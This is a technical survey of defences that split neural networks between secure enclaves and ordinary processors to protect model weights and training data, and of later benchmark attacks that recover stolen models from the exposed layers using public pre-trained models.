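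Liu and colleagues at Northwestern considered using DarkneTZ but wrote their own program because DarkneTZ cannot swap layers during a run. Swapping explains most of the difference in the two programs' results. DarkneTZ loads a few layers into secure memory and keeps them there, leaving the rest outside, so each image requires only a short exchange between the normal and secure worlds. Liu's program kept every layer's weights secret but had to pass them through encrypted storage repeatedly.

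The Northwestern test also measured training, which changes the weights, so the program had to save each layer as well as load it. Saving was much slower than loading because the program had to delete the old copy and create a new one. An app that only runs inference could skip saving and should slow down less, so the test is a poor guide to inference speed. It does show that the slowdown from running a model through a small enclave in pieces can outweigh the memory saved.

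The shortage of secure memory was partly due to configuration. Liu and colleagues gave their trusted application 60 MB and raised the limit to 250 MB in other tests. Mo and colleagues note in the PPFL paper that TrustZone itself sets no limit, but they advise keeping the enclave small because a larger one gives attackers more to target.

### The exposed layers and model theft

DarkneTZ described its goal as "model privacy" and measured it by how well an attacker could identify the training data. Its experiments did not test whether an attacker could use the exposed layers to rebuild the model. Testing that would require copying those layers, replacing the missing ones and measuring the accuracy of the resulting surrogate model.

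There was good reason to expect this attack to work, because with a network as large as VGG-16, nearly all the trained weights would be in ordinary memory. Developers routinely build new models from trained layers. PPFL offers this as an option, in which the server keeps the early layers of a public pre-trained model and replaces the last ones with newly trained layers. A thief could do the same with a private model's exposed layers and a small set of labelled examples.

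VanNostrand and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that Mo's first design did not address the proprietary information in model files. Zhang and colleagues later tested designs of this kind, including DarkneTZ, against model theft. They found that the exposed layers gave a thief a substantial advantage over one facing a fully shielded model.

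## Other ways to divide a network, 2018–2023

Mo's group kept the last layers in the enclave because those layers reveal the most about the training data. Other groups in the same years chose the first layers, layers in the middle or a small number of individual weights. Their choices differed partly because some wanted to protect a user's photograph, while others wanted to protect the correctness of an answer or the weights themselves. In 2018 Tramèr and Boneh kept the non-linear operations, which take little compute, in the enclave and ran all the linear layers outside it. Their design did not hide the weights, but later groups adapted it by disguising the weights before sending them out.

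### The first layers, to hide a photograph

*YerbaBuena* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) aims to let companies run image classifiers on rented cloud servers without showing users' pictures to the servers' owners. Its example is a photograph taken from the driver's seat of a Tesla in a tunnel. The car's screens show a map, the speed and the driver's albums, so anyone who sees the picture can work out where the driver is going and how fast.

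The activations of a network's early layers still resemble the input photograph. Each filter (a small set of weights that slides across the image) produces a small picture in which edges and outlines remain visible. Gu and colleagues therefore ran the first few layers in an SGX enclave, which received the photograph in encrypted form, and ran the rest outside. They also kept the list of class names in the enclave, so an observer could see the scores from the outside layers but not which class each score belonged to.

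Keeping the early layers' weights secret also protects the photograph, because an attacker who had those weights could search for a picture that produces the observed activations. The enclave rejects inputs without a valid user's key, so an attacker cannot feed it pictures to learn how it transforms them.

To decide how many layers to shield, the researchers turned each layer's activations into pictures and showed them to a second classifier. If its scores for such a picture resembled its scores for the original photograph, the activations still gave away the content. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

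D = Σ p(k) log(p(k) / q(k))

Here p(k) is the score of class k for the photograph and q(k) is its score for the activation picture. D is zero when the two lists of scores match and grows as they move apart. As a baseline, they calculated D for an observer who knows nothing and gives every class the same score. They allowed a cut at a layer only if the most revealing picture from that layer, and from every later one, was further from the photograph than this uninformed guess. The rule gave these cuts:

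| Classifier | Layers in total | Layers in the enclave | Share of computation in the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet Reference | 17 | 4 | 20.9% |
| Extraction | 28 | 3 | 10.9% |
| DenseNet | 306 | 21 | 30.3% |

DenseNet shows why the rule has to cover later layers too. Some of its layers collect the outputs of all the layers before them in the same block, which brings back details that had disappeared. At layer 4, the lowest divergence was 5.24, well above the baseline of 3.00, but at layer 5 it fell to 2.27. The baseline depends on the photograph and was 3.00 for both DenseNet and the Darknet model, so the cuts appear to be based on a single photograph.

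Elgamal and Nahrstedt (2020), in *Serdab*, applied the same idea to home security cameras but used a simpler test, the size of the activation pictures. They asked ten people to name the object in pictures from various layers. The volunteers were always right above 110 by 110 pixels, but their accuracy dropped sharply between 18 by 18 and 12 by 12. *Serdab* therefore lets layers run outside the enclave once the pictures have shrunk below about 20 by 20.

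GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet shrink their images slowly. They had used 80% of their running time before the images were small enough to pass to a GPU, which left the GPU little to do. Serdab adds a second enclave on another machine. Activations travel between the two enclaves encrypted, so the designer can cut the network at any layer. The enclaves also work on successive video frames at the same time. With two enclaves and a GPU, Elgamal and Nahrstedt processed 10,800 frames 3.2 to 4.7 times as fast as with a single enclave.

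Testing with human volunteers is a weak check, because activations can hold information that people cannot see. Gu and colleagues make this point, and for this reason hide the early weights as well as the early activations.

Neither system was designed to stop a phone's owner from stealing a model. YerbaBuena uploads its later layers without encryption, and those layers did 70% to 89% of the computation in the three classifiers. Hiding a photograph from the phone's owner achieves nothing if the owner took it. Early layers are also a poor choice for protecting a company's investment, because a thief can get the generic features they detect from a public model.

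### Layers in the middle

*AegisDNN*, by Xiang, Wang and colleagues, deals with self-driving cars and robots, where an attacker might want to change the weights rather than copy them. Flipping a few well-chosen bits in memory can make a classifier useless. An attacker can flip them with a laser, or with a program that reads memory cells so often that it disturbs their neighbours.

The researchers measured how often a network's output was wrong when they corrupted each layer, then used the enclave to run the layers whose corruption caused the most errors. These could be anywhere in the network, so a forward pass might enter and leave the enclave several times. Running the whole network in the enclave would have been too slow for a car, which has to react before a deadline. AlexNet took more than 40 times as long in an SGX enclave as on a GPU.

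A network of 20 layers has more than a million possible combinations of shielded and unshielded layers. To avoid testing them all, Xiang and colleagues trained a model to predict the error rate of each combination. They then used dynamic programming, which builds a good overall choice from good choices for smaller parts of the problem, to search for a combination that met both the deadline and a limit on errors. In their tests, this reduced wrong answers by as much as 88.8% compared with an unprotected GPU. The system missed at most 1.7% of its deadlines, in cases where full shielding missed 96.5% or more.

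These results do not show that AegisDNN prevents theft. A layer that is sensitive to errors may still be easy for a thief to replace, and the weights of all the unshielded layers stay readable on the GPU. The researchers wanted to hide the critical weights mainly because an attacker needs them to find the bits worth flipping.

*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) addresses weight theft and chooses at random which eligible operations to run on the GPU. It keeps the network's first two operations in the enclave, then sends each later eligible operation to the GPU with a probability of 80%. An operation is eligible if multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. This is true of linear layers, ReLU and pooling, which shrinks activation maps by averaging neighbouring values or keeping the largest.

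SOTER chooses at random which layers to offload to the GPU. An attacker cannot predict the choice, but anyone who watches the GPU can see which layers arrive. SOTER's protection therefore depends mostly on how it disguises the offloaded weights.

### A small share of the weights

A designer can also divide the network within its layers, weight by weight. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 review of defences includes a scheme called Magnitude, which uses the enclave to hold the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values. The reasoning is that a large weight affects a layer's output more than a small one does.

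Linear arithmetic makes this split simple. If A holds the large weights, with zeros everywhere else, and B holds the remaining weights, then

Wx = Ax + Bx

The GPU calculates Bx, and the enclave calculates Ax and adds the two results. In VGG-16's 4,096-by-4,096 layer, A would hold about 168,000 weights. Storing them would take 0.67 MB at 32 bits each, plus space to record their positions. The enclave would do 1% of the multiplications.

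But an attacker could read 99% of the weights, and a weight's size is only a rough guide to its importance, because many small weights can together have a large effect. The attacker can also see from the gaps in B where the missing weights belong, and knows that each is at least as large as any that remain.

In *NNSplitter* (2023), the company ships the complete network with a few weights altered so that its accuracy collapses, and the enclave keeps the original values. An optimisation procedure determines which weights to alter. The enclave can correct a layer's output by multiplying the layer's input by the difference between the original and altered weights and adding the result. This takes little computation because the difference is zero almost everywhere.

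The scheme depends on a thief being unable to find the altered weights or compensate for them. Very large replacement values would do great damage but would stand out, so *NNSplitter* keeps every altered weight within its layer's normal range. If the scheme altered the weights with the largest gradients, an attacker could calculate the gradients and check the same weights. The optimisation procedure is meant to avoid this by not choosing weights by gradient size.

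Hiding the positions does not guarantee protection. The stolen copy still contains nearly all of the company's real weights, and a thief does not need the exact originals, only values that make the network work again. The designers therefore tested whether an attacker could restore the accuracy by fine-tuning on a limited amount of training data.

### Sending out the linear layers

Designs that shield only a few layers or weights leave the rest unencrypted. Slalom, by Tramèr and Boneh, instead divides the work by type of operation. The GPU does all the heavy multiplication, while the enclave does the non-linear operations and masks the activations before each linear layer. Slalom was meant for a cloud server whose owner already has the model but should not see a customer's input.

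The examples below follow their notation, which writes a layer's activations as a row, so the linear step is y = xW. Each column of W then holds the weights for one output. The cycle for one layer is:

1. Before the input arrives, the enclave picks a random mask r, calculates u = rW and stores the result.
2. When the enclave has the activations x, it sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU calculates (x + r)W, which equals xW + u, and sends it back.
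4. The enclave subtracts u to get xW, applies the non-linear function and starts the next layer.

If W = [[1,2],[3,4]], x = [1,1] and r = [10,20], the enclave calculates u = rW = [70,100] in advance. The GPU receives x + r = [11,21], multiplies it by W and returns [74,106]. The enclave then subtracts u to get xW = [4,6].

With ordinary numbers, an attacker could still learn a little from the masked values. If x and r both lie between 0 and 100, a sum of 0 means both are 0. Slalom therefore rounds all values to integers and does the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Every masked value is then equally likely, whatever x is. The rounding reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

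The enclave can use each mask only once, because if it masked two inputs with the same r, an observer could subtract one masked value from the other to get the difference between the inputs. In 2026 Saini and colleagues exploited secret noise that enclaves reuse.

Calculating u takes as many multiplications as calculating xW directly, so Slalom does not reduce the enclave's total work if the enclave has to prepare its own masks. It lets the enclave do that work between requests, which suits a service whose requests arrive irregularly. With the masks already prepared, Tramèr and Boneh measured 13 times the throughput of running everything in an SGX enclave for VGG-16, and 5 times for a version of MobileNet, which does far less multiplication per layer. The masking also requires constant communication between the enclave and the GPU, with more than 50 MB of traffic for one VGG-16 image.

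The GPU holds W in plaintext throughout this process. This is harmless on the model owner's server, but on a customer's phone it exposes the model to theft.

### Disguising the weights

ShadowNet, a TrustZone system first published in 2020, and SOTER adapted the cycle to hide the weights. Before the first run, the company or its enclave applies a secret transformation to the weight matrix W. The outside processor stores only the disguised matrix W′ and multiplies the activations by it. The enclave then undoes the transformation on the result, applies the non-linear operations and disguises the activations again before sending them out. Offloading the multiplication helps the enclave only if restoring the result takes much less work than the multiplication.

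Scaling and shuffling the columns meets this requirement. Start again with W = [[1,2],[3,4]] and x = [1,1], and leave x unmasked to keep the example short. Multiply the first column by 2 and the second by 3:

[[1,2],[3,4]] → [[2,6],[6,12]]

Then swap the columns:

W′ = [[6,2],[12,6]]

The outside processor calculates xW′ = [18,8]. The enclave swaps the two numbers back to get [8,18], then divides by 2 and 3 to recover [4,6] without having to multiply by W.

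For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the processor outside the enclave does about 16.8 million multiplications. The enclave puts the 4,096 outputs back in order and does one division for each. It stores only 4,096 scale factors and the order of the columns, whereas the weight matrix W would take up 64 MiB.

This disguise preserves much of the weights' structure. In W′ the column [6,12] is a multiple of the original column [2,4], so the second weight is still twice the first. Adding a different random number to every weight would remove that pattern. If F is a random matrix the same size as W, such as [[5,−1],[2,7]], the outside processor receives W + F = [[6,1],[5,11]] and returns [11,12], which is xW + xF. The enclave then has to subtract xF = [7,6] to recover xW.

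Because F is a full matrix, calculating xF takes as many multiplications as calculating xW, so an enclave that could do it quickly could run the layer itself. Slalom avoids this problem for its input masks because the enclave chooses r and knows W before the input arrives, so it can calculate rW in advance. The enclave cannot calculate xF in advance because x changes with every input. Designers of weight disguises therefore had to use secrets with a simple structure, which an attacker can look for.

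SOTER uses the simplest secret, a single number for each layer, which Shen and colleagues call a blinding coin. With a coin of 5, W becomes [[5,10],[15,20]], the GPU returns [20,30], and the enclave divides by 5. If several consecutive layers are offloaded, the GPU runs them all and the enclave divides once by the product of their coins. ReLU can also run on the GPU, since multiplying its input by 5 multiplies its output by 5.

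The enclave must also scale what it sends out. Suppose the GPU returns [20,30] and the next operation is a ReLU inside the enclave. The enclave recovers [4,6], which ReLU leaves unchanged because both numbers are positive. If the enclave then sent [4,6] to the GPU, an observer could divide the first list by the second and find the coin, 5. SOTER therefore gives every operation a coin, including those inside the enclave, so the division gives only a number that combines two secrets.

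Shen and colleagues tested SOTER on a desktop-class machine with SGX and an Nvidia graphics card. It ran six common networks 1.21 to 4.29 times as fast as a system that kept everything in the enclave. The enclave was still the slowest part, taking 25 of the 45 milliseconds needed to process one image on VGG-19, a slightly larger relative of VGG-16. SOTER did not lose accuracy, because dividing by the coins recovers the original result.

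### Hiding filters among decoys

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) combined scaling and shuffling with a version of the random matrix F that needs less computation. They built the system, *ShadowNet*, for TrustZone on the same type of HiKey 960 board that Mo's group used for DarkneTZ. Some of them had also worked on the study that extracted models from the memory of Android apps.

ShadowNet adds a few random filters to each convolutional layer. It multiplies each real filter by its own secret factor and adds one of the random filters to it:

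ŵ(i) = λ(i) w(i) + f(j)

Here w(i) is a real filter, λ(i) is its secret factor and f(j) is the random filter that the designer picked for it. ShadowNet then shuffles the disguised filters together with the random ones and sends them all out. The outside processor calculates the output of every filter without knowing which are real. The enclave knows, so it can subtract the random filter's output and divide:

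y(i) = (ŷ(i) − output of f(j)) / λ(i)

In the small example, the columns of W serve as filters. With f = [1,5] and the same factors 2 and 3, the first column becomes 2 × [1,3] + [1,5] = [3,11], and the second becomes 3 × [2,4] + [1,5] = [7,17]. The outside processor receives these two columns and f in shuffled order and returns, say, [24,6,14]. The enclave identifies 6 as the result for f and calculates (14 − 6)/2 = 4 and (24 − 6)/3 = 6.

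The outside processor therefore does the multiplication for the mask, which would be too much computation for the enclave. Sun and colleagues added about 20% more filters to each layer, so a layer with 64 real filters had 76 in all. Because there are fewer random filters than real ones, several real filters share each random one. Using more random filters would increase secrecy, but the model's size and running time would grow in proportion.

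MobileNet also uses depthwise layers, in which each filter handles a single input channel. ShadowNet only scales and shuffles the filters in these layers, and it applies the inverse scaling to the input so that the factors cancel.

ShadowNet also masks activations as Slalom does, with a new mask for every layer and every run. The masks for a single MobileNet image took up 37 MB and took around 200 milliseconds to load. Preparing masks for 100 images took 97 seconds. An app that processed live video would use them up in under a minute and then have to wait for more.

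The following results compare ShadowNet with the unprotected network on the board's ordinary processor. The last column shows the time ShadowNet saved by moving the linear layers to the board's graphics chip.

| Network | Extra time per image | Increase | Time saved by the graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 252 ms | 160% | 15 ms |
| ResNet-44 | 30 ms | 110% | 5 ms |
| ResNet-404 | 281 ms | 150% | 8 ms |
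| YOLOv4-tiny | 451 ms | 70% | 30 ms |
| MiniVGG | 5 ms | 60% | 1 ms |

ShadowNet sends the linear layers out of the enclave to use the graphics chip, but the chip cut its running time by only 2% to 9%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the board's graphics chip being only about twice as fast as its processor, and to switching between the enclave and the chip after every layer, which used up much of the gain. Slalom and SOTER ran on much more powerful graphics cards, so their speed-ups are a poor guide to phones of that period.

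Compared with running the whole network in the enclave, the secure memory needed fell from 44 MB to 4 MB for MiniVGG, but only from 61 MB to 48 MB for MobileNet. The researchers had to increase the board's secure memory from 16 MB to 64 MB. They also stopped OP-TEE from setting up the trusted application's entire memory again at each call, which nearly halved ResNet-44's running time.

### Catching a processor that cheats

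An enclave that sends out its multiplication has to trust the answers or check them. Calculating the answer again would defeat the purpose. Slalom uses a test that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave picks a secret random list s and calculates Ws in advance. When the GPU returns a supposed result y, the enclave checks whether

y · s = x · (Ws)

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. With the same W and x as before and s = [2,5], Ws is [12,26]. The correct answer [4,6] gives 38 on both sides, but a false answer of [4,7] gives 43 on the left.

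A false answer can pass by luck, but this becomes less likely as the range of possible values for s grows, and the enclave can repeat the test with another list. Tramèr and Boneh calculated that with two repetitions per layer, a server had less than one chance in 22 billion of getting a wrong result past the enclave in a 50-layer network. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, each test needs 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. With checking alone, VGG-16 ran 20 times as fast as it did inside the enclave, and adding masks reduced this to about 11 times.

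SOTER's enclave checks the GPU's results by sending it test inputs with precomputed answers. An attacker who learned to recognise a fixed set of tests could answer those correctly and falsify everything else, but computing new answers from scratch would take too long. Shen and colleagues therefore prepared ten random inputs for each offloaded operation, along with their correct outputs, which the enclave combines into new tests as needed.

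In the earlier example, suppose the enclave has stored two tests for W′ = [[6,2],[12,6]]. The input [1,0] gives [6,2], and [0,1] gives [12,6]. The enclave picks the random numbers 2 and 3 and combines the inputs into [2,3]. The correct answer is then 2 × [6,2] + 3 × [12,6] = [48,22], which the enclave can calculate without multiplying by the matrix. SOTER sends the GPU a fresh test each time it sends activations. If the GPU's answer is wrong, SOTER can abandon the run and disguise the weights again with new coins.

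SOTER keeps the first two operations in the enclave partly to hide which inputs are tests. If the GPU ran the first layer, an attacker who had supplied the photograph would recognise it as the real input and know that the other input was a test.

The mixing works only for linear operations. Shen and colleagues extend it to every eligible operation, including ReLU. This is a mistake because ReLU does not distribute over addition, so a ReLU on the GPU would need a different check.

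When the researchers randomly changed the offloaded weights 10,000 times, SOTER caught every change, 99.9% of them within ten tests, and raised no false alarms. Random changes are easy to catch because they affect the results for real inputs and tests alike. A more capable attacker would try to tell the two apart and falsify only the results for real inputs. SOTER argued that this was impossible because the distances between tests followed the same kind of distribution as those between ordinary inputs. But the tests have another kind of pattern, since every test for an operation is a mixture of the same ten stored inputs. Saini and colleagues later got around the check.

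### How the designers tested for theft

In ShadowNet, many original layers could produce the same disguised layer, depending on the choice of secrets. Sun and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees the disguised weights and the masked activations cannot tell which of these original layers is the real one. Even a disguised layer with only 16 filters has about 2^268 possible originals.

The size of the set matters only if the attacker has no other reason to prefer some candidates over others. Candidates that fit the evidence equally well remain equally likely only if they were equally likely to begin with. An attacker who has the public base model that the company fine-tuned has good reason to favour candidates close to that model.

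They also tried to steal a model in practice. They copied ShadowNet's disguised weights into the convolutional layers of a surrogate model, froze those layers and trained the rest on the victim model's outputs. For comparison, they repeated the attack with random weights and with an ordinary surrogate that used no weights from the victim.

| Accuracy of | Knockoff attack | MixMatch attack |
|---|---|---|
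| Victim model | 81.6% | 98.1% |
| Ordinary surrogate | 36.6% | 95.8% |
| Surrogate with disguised weights | 31.1% | 92.3% |
| Surrogate with random weights | 36.2% | 92.4% |

The disguised weights were no more useful to the attacker than random ones. But this attacker did not try to undo the scaling, the shuffling or the added filters, so the experiment does not show how hard the original weights are to recover. The MixMatch attacker also did nearly as well as the victim without any of the victim's weights, using 8,000 queries and another 8,000 unlabelled images, so stolen weights could have helped little in that test.

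Shen and colleagues gave their attacker an architecture related to the victim's and artificial data equal in size to 10% of the training set. The attacker's surrogate model became more accurate as AegisDNN ran more layers unprotected on the GPU. Against SOTER, the surrogate's accuracy stayed about the same as against eNNclave, an earlier system that lost 1% to 5.5% of its accuracy by replacing the offloaded layers with public ones.

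In SOTER's tests, too, the attacker filled in the unknown weights with random numbers. SOTER multiplies all the weights in an offloaded layer by the same secret number, so their proportions stay visible and the attacker is missing only that number. The layers that SOTER keeps in the enclave are harder to replace, unless the attacker can take similar ones from a public base model. The attacker had no such model in ShadowNet's or SOTER's tests, but Zhang and colleagues provided one in theirs in 2023.

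## Testing the defences with public pre-trained models, 2023–2024

Zhang and colleagues posted *No Privacy Left Outside* in 2023 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They rebuilt five partial defences (DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet) and used a public base model to attack each one. On average, the attacker's copy was nearly as accurate as one taken from an unprotected phone.

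### An attack in three phases

To initialise the surrogate model, the attacker first works out the network's architecture from the offloaded part and the model's answers. The attacker then downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture and overwrites its weights with any that the defence leaves exposed. Against DarkneTZ, this replaces every layer except the last. Against Serdab, it replaces every layer after the first four, which keep their public weights. Against Magnitude, it replaces individual weights, and the shielded ones keep their public values.

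In the second phase, the attacker runs the victim model on a small set of images and trains the surrogate on the resulting labels. Zhang and colleagues used Knockoff Nets, a published stealing program. The training can be short because most of the network already works. In ResNet18, a common image classifier, the last layer for a task with 100 classes has 51,200 weights, less than 0.5% of the total. An attacker who has the rest needs to train only that layer, and a few hundred labelled images can provide much of the training it needs.

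The third phase is membership inference. The app returns only labels, so the attacker can't see how confident the victim model is. But the attacker runs the surrogate on their own computer and can read its scores. Because the surrogate contains many of the victim's weights, it tends to be more confident about the victim's training images than about new ones. The attacker trains a second classifier to recognise this difference, using separate images whose membership is known, then applies it to the surrogate's scores.

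In the fully shielded baseline, the attacker has the same public model and the same number of queries but none of the victim's weights. Comparing the two attacks therefore isolates what the exposed weights contribute:

gain = accuracy with public model, queries and exposed weights − accuracy with public model and queries

This comparison measures how much an attacker gains from the readable layers beyond what a public model already provides, whereas designers had mostly asked whether an attacker could read a particular layer. Hiding a layer achieves little if a public model contains a good substitute for it, or if the attacker can quickly retrain it using the layers that remain visible.

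### Removing ShadowNet's disguise

ShadowNet leaves no weights in plain form, so the attacker has to undo its disguise before the first phase. According to Zhang and colleagues, ShadowNet adds a random filter, or mask, to each real filter, then shuffles the results together with the masks. It uses fewer masks than real filters and sends all the masks out of TrustZone, so the attacker can look for pairs of filters that share a mask.

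Suppose the real filters are [1,3] and [2,4] and the random filter is [1,5]. The outside processor then holds [2,8], [3,9] and [1,5] in an unknown order. Subtracting [1,5] from [2,8] gives the first real filter, [1,3]. Subtracting [2,8] from [3,9] also cancels the mask but leaves only the difference between the two real filters, [1,1].

The attacker can tell when a mask has cancelled out because trained weights vary much less than the random ones. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one filter from the other in every pair in a layer and kept the results whose variance was below 0.01. They then discarded those that were only differences between real filters. A layer with 64 real and 12 random filters has just 2,850 pairs to check.

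To restore the original order of the recovered filters, the researchers matched each one to the most similar filter in the same layer of the public model and gave it that filter's position. This placed more than 95% of the filters correctly. ShadowNet's designers had proved that many original layers were possible, but an attacker can use the public model to pick out the most likely one.

However, this version of ShadowNet leaves out the secret factor by which the original design multiplies each real filter. With a factor of 2, the first filter would become [3,11]. The attacker could still subtract the mask, but the result would be [2,6], twice the real filter, and the search for a match would have to allow for the unknown scale. The benchmark therefore shows that the masking and shuffling are weak, but it does not fully test the published design.

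### What the attacks recovered

The main experiments used three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) and four image datasets, making 12 cases. CIFAR-10 and STL10 each contain ten kinds of object, and CIFAR-100 contains 100. UTKFace contains photographs of faces, which the networks had to sort into four racial categories. Zhang and colleagues generally set up each defence as its designers recommended.

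For each case, they divided the attack's accuracy by its accuracy against the fully shielded baseline, then averaged the ratios. A perfect partial defence would score 1.00. The table gives these averages and the accuracies for one case, ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100.

| Protection | Stealing, average ratio | Stealing, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Membership, average ratio | Membership, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 |
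|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unshielded) | 4.28 | 81.63% | 1.39 | 82.75% |
| DarkneTZ (last layer) | 3.92 | 70.11% | 1.28 | 81.10% |
| Serdab (first four layers) | 4.03 | 78.01% | 1.34 | 82.92% |
| Magnitude (largest 1% of weights) | 3.91 | 74.84% | 1.25 | 67.55% |
| SOTER (random 20% of layers) | 3.76 | 79.28% | 1.16 | 76.31% |
| ShadowNet (disguised linear layers) | 4.28 | 78.51% | 1.39 | 83.73% |
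| Fully shielded | 1.00 | 15.41% | 1.00 | 50.00% |

In the ResNet18 example, DarkneTZ reduced the surrogate's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points compared with no shielding, but the surrogate was still almost 55 points more accurate than one built against a fully shielded model. Serdab reduced accuracy even less. Fine-tuning often changes early layers only slightly, which would explain why the public model's first four layers worked well in place of the hidden ones.

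The average of 4.28 for ShadowNet appears to be a mistake, because the 12 individual results average about 3.98. That would put ShadowNet between DarkneTZ and Serdab instead of level with no protection. The correction weakens the paper's claim that ShadowNet was the least secure of the five, but 3.98 is still far from 1.00.

SOTER did best against membership inference, with the lowest attack accuracy in seven of the 12 cases. Its average ratio of 1.16 means the attack was right about 58% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for an unshielded model and 50% for guessing. SOTER also put more layers in the enclave than any other defence in the test, so this protection required more computation there.

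A surrogate can also help an attacker fool the victim model. Zhang and colleagues made small changes to images so that the surrogate misclassified them, then gave the same images to the victim. When DarkneTZ shielded part of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, 99.68% of the images also fooled the victim, compared with 25.98% when the whole model was shielded.

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, adds two larger networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, for a total of 20 cases. The average stealing ratios were 4.27 for DarkneTZ, 4.10 for Serdab, 3.85 for Magnitude and 4.20 for SOTER, compared with 4.57 for an unshielded model. The paper gives 4.56 for ShadowNet, but the individual results average about 4.39.

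Magnitude came close to full shielding in two cases, both on ResNet34. The surrogate reached only 14.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.07% under full shielding, and 45.87% on UTKFace, compared with 46.16%. But on CIFAR-100, with the same network and defence, the surrogate reached 74.68%. Testing only the first two cases would have made Magnitude look much more effective than it is.

### How much would have to be shielded

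The obvious remedy is to put more of the network in the enclave. Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest amount that would bring an attack down to the fully shielded baseline. They wrote this as a search for the best configuration C:

minimise cost(C), subject to |risk(C) − risk(full shielding)| < Δ

Here risk is the attack's success, Δ is the difference the company will tolerate, and cost is the percentage of the network's additions and multiplications done in the enclave. They enlarged the shielded part step by step and repeated the attacks each time. ShadowNet was not included because it has no such setting to adjust. These are the average shares of computation that the enclave needed across the 12 cases:

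| How the shielded part grows | To match full shielding against stealing | To match full shielding against membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| From the last layer backwards | 82.13% | 16.51% |
| From the first layer forwards | 94.88% | 68.46% |
| By adding the next-largest weights | 90.60% | 56.05% |
| By adding random layers | 95.42% | 42.28% |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Protecting AlexNet from model stealing by shielding its last layers required the enclave to do all the computation for CIFAR-10 but only 39.44% for STL10, although both tasks have ten classes. For ResNet18, the enclave had to do 100% of the computation for STL10 and 37.46% for UTKFace. Zhang and colleagues found no way to predict these figures without running the attacks.

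The paper argues that repeating the search for every combination of network and data would take too much computation. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a general rule, but a company that ships one model could run the search for that model. The bigger obstacle is how much of the work the enclave may have to do. The paper assumes that an enclave is about 30 times slower than a GPU. At that rate, doing 82% of the work in the enclave would take about 25 times as long as running everything on the GPU, even without counting the time to move data. This would not be much faster than full shielding, and a better attack could later make the chosen setting unsafe.

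Counting computation also leaves out memory, which is often the tighter limit in TrustZone. Late layers tend to have many weights relative to their computation, so shielding a modest share of the computation can still require more secure memory than a phone provides. Zhang and colleagues checked their overhead measure with a timing test on Intel SGX. The test showed that running time rose with the share of computation in the enclave, but it did not establish which configurations would fit on a phone.

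### Why DarkneTZ had passed its own test

In 2020, Mo and colleagues reported that hiding the last layer reduced membership inference to about the level of guessing. The attack was right about 64% of the time on average in the later benchmark, with the same layer hidden. Hiding the layer removed less than a third of the attacker's advantage over guessing.

The two results are compatible because the attacks were different. Mo's attacker relied on the victim model's own gradients, which it could not obtain without the missing last layer. The attacker in the benchmark trained a replacement for the last layer and then examined the completed surrogate. Li and colleagues call the attackers in DarkneTZ's and Magnitude's original tests naive because those attackers did not start from a pre-trained model or use public data.

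The search for a safe partition also supports part of Mo's reasoning, that later layers hold more information about individual training records. Stopping membership inference by shielding from the output end required shielding 16.51% of the computation on average, compared with between 42% and 68% for the other methods. For VGG16 on UTKFace, 3.01% was enough. DarkneTZ's designers therefore chose a sensible end of the network for their purpose, although shielding one layer was usually not enough.

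Shielding from the output end was much less useful against theft. It still had to cover 82% of the computation on average, because a thief can use any trained layer, whether or not that layer reveals much about particular records.

### Training first and splitting afterwards

Zhang and colleagues trace these failures to the order in which companies build and protect their models. A company downloads a public base model, trains it on private data and only then decides which parts to hide. That training adjusts the weights in every layer, so both the shielded and offloaded parts contain something learned from the private data.

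Choosing a better place to split the network doesn't solve this problem, even if some layers are more valuable than others. Serdab shielded the early layers, which were easy to replace, and left outside the later ones, which held most of what the thief needed. DarkneTZ hid the most specialised layer, but the thief could retrain it using all the others.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that weights outside the enclave should never have been trained on private data. eNNclave had already met this condition by keeping its last layers in the enclave and using a public model's layers outside. But when Zhang's team tested this design on their own networks with only the last layer in the enclave, accuracy fell by 34% on average, far more than the 1% to 5.5% that SOTER's designers had reported for eNNclave. The team's alternative, TEESlice, adds small private parts throughout a public network and trains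 only those parts.

The experiments fit this explanation but do not separate it from other possible explanations. A direct test would keep the split fixed and vary how much private training changes the exposed layers. If the explanation is right, the thief should gain less when those layers stay closer to their public values.

### How far the results apply

The stealing ratios depend heavily on the query limit of less than 1% of the training set, which keeps the fully shielded baseline low and the ratios high. If more queries raised the ResNet18 baseline from 15.41% to 60%, the ratio for the unshielded model would fall from 5.3 to less than 1.4, although the model would be no safer. Zhang and colleagues tried query limits from 50 to 30,000 images, but only against full shielding and their own design. It is therefore unknown how much the exposed weights would help an attacker with thousands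 of queries against the other five defences.

The number of possible answers also affects the ratios. On UTKFace, a thief facing full shielding already reached 45% to 49% accuracy, so even a perfect copy could score only slightly more than twice that baseline. With VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the baseline was 10.93% and the unshielded ratio was 6.66. Individual accuracies are therefore a better guide to the danger than an average ratio such as 3.92.

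The same effect appears in a small test with BART, a language model, on three tasks with two possible answers each. Stealing accuracy averaged 81.46% without shielding and 56.05% with full shielding, a ratio of only 1.45. Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice on BART but not the five older defences, so their evidence against those defences comes entirely from image classifiers far smaller than current language models.

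The membership results assume that apps return only labels. If an app also returned confidence scores, an attacker could learn something about membership even from a fully shielded model, so the baseline would rise above 50% and the gap between it and the partial defences would shrink. The tested models were also easy to attack. The ResNet18 model in the CIFAR-100 membership test, for example, classified 99.99% of its training images correctly but only 61.69% of new ones. A model with a smaller difference between the two would probably leak less, with or without an enclave.

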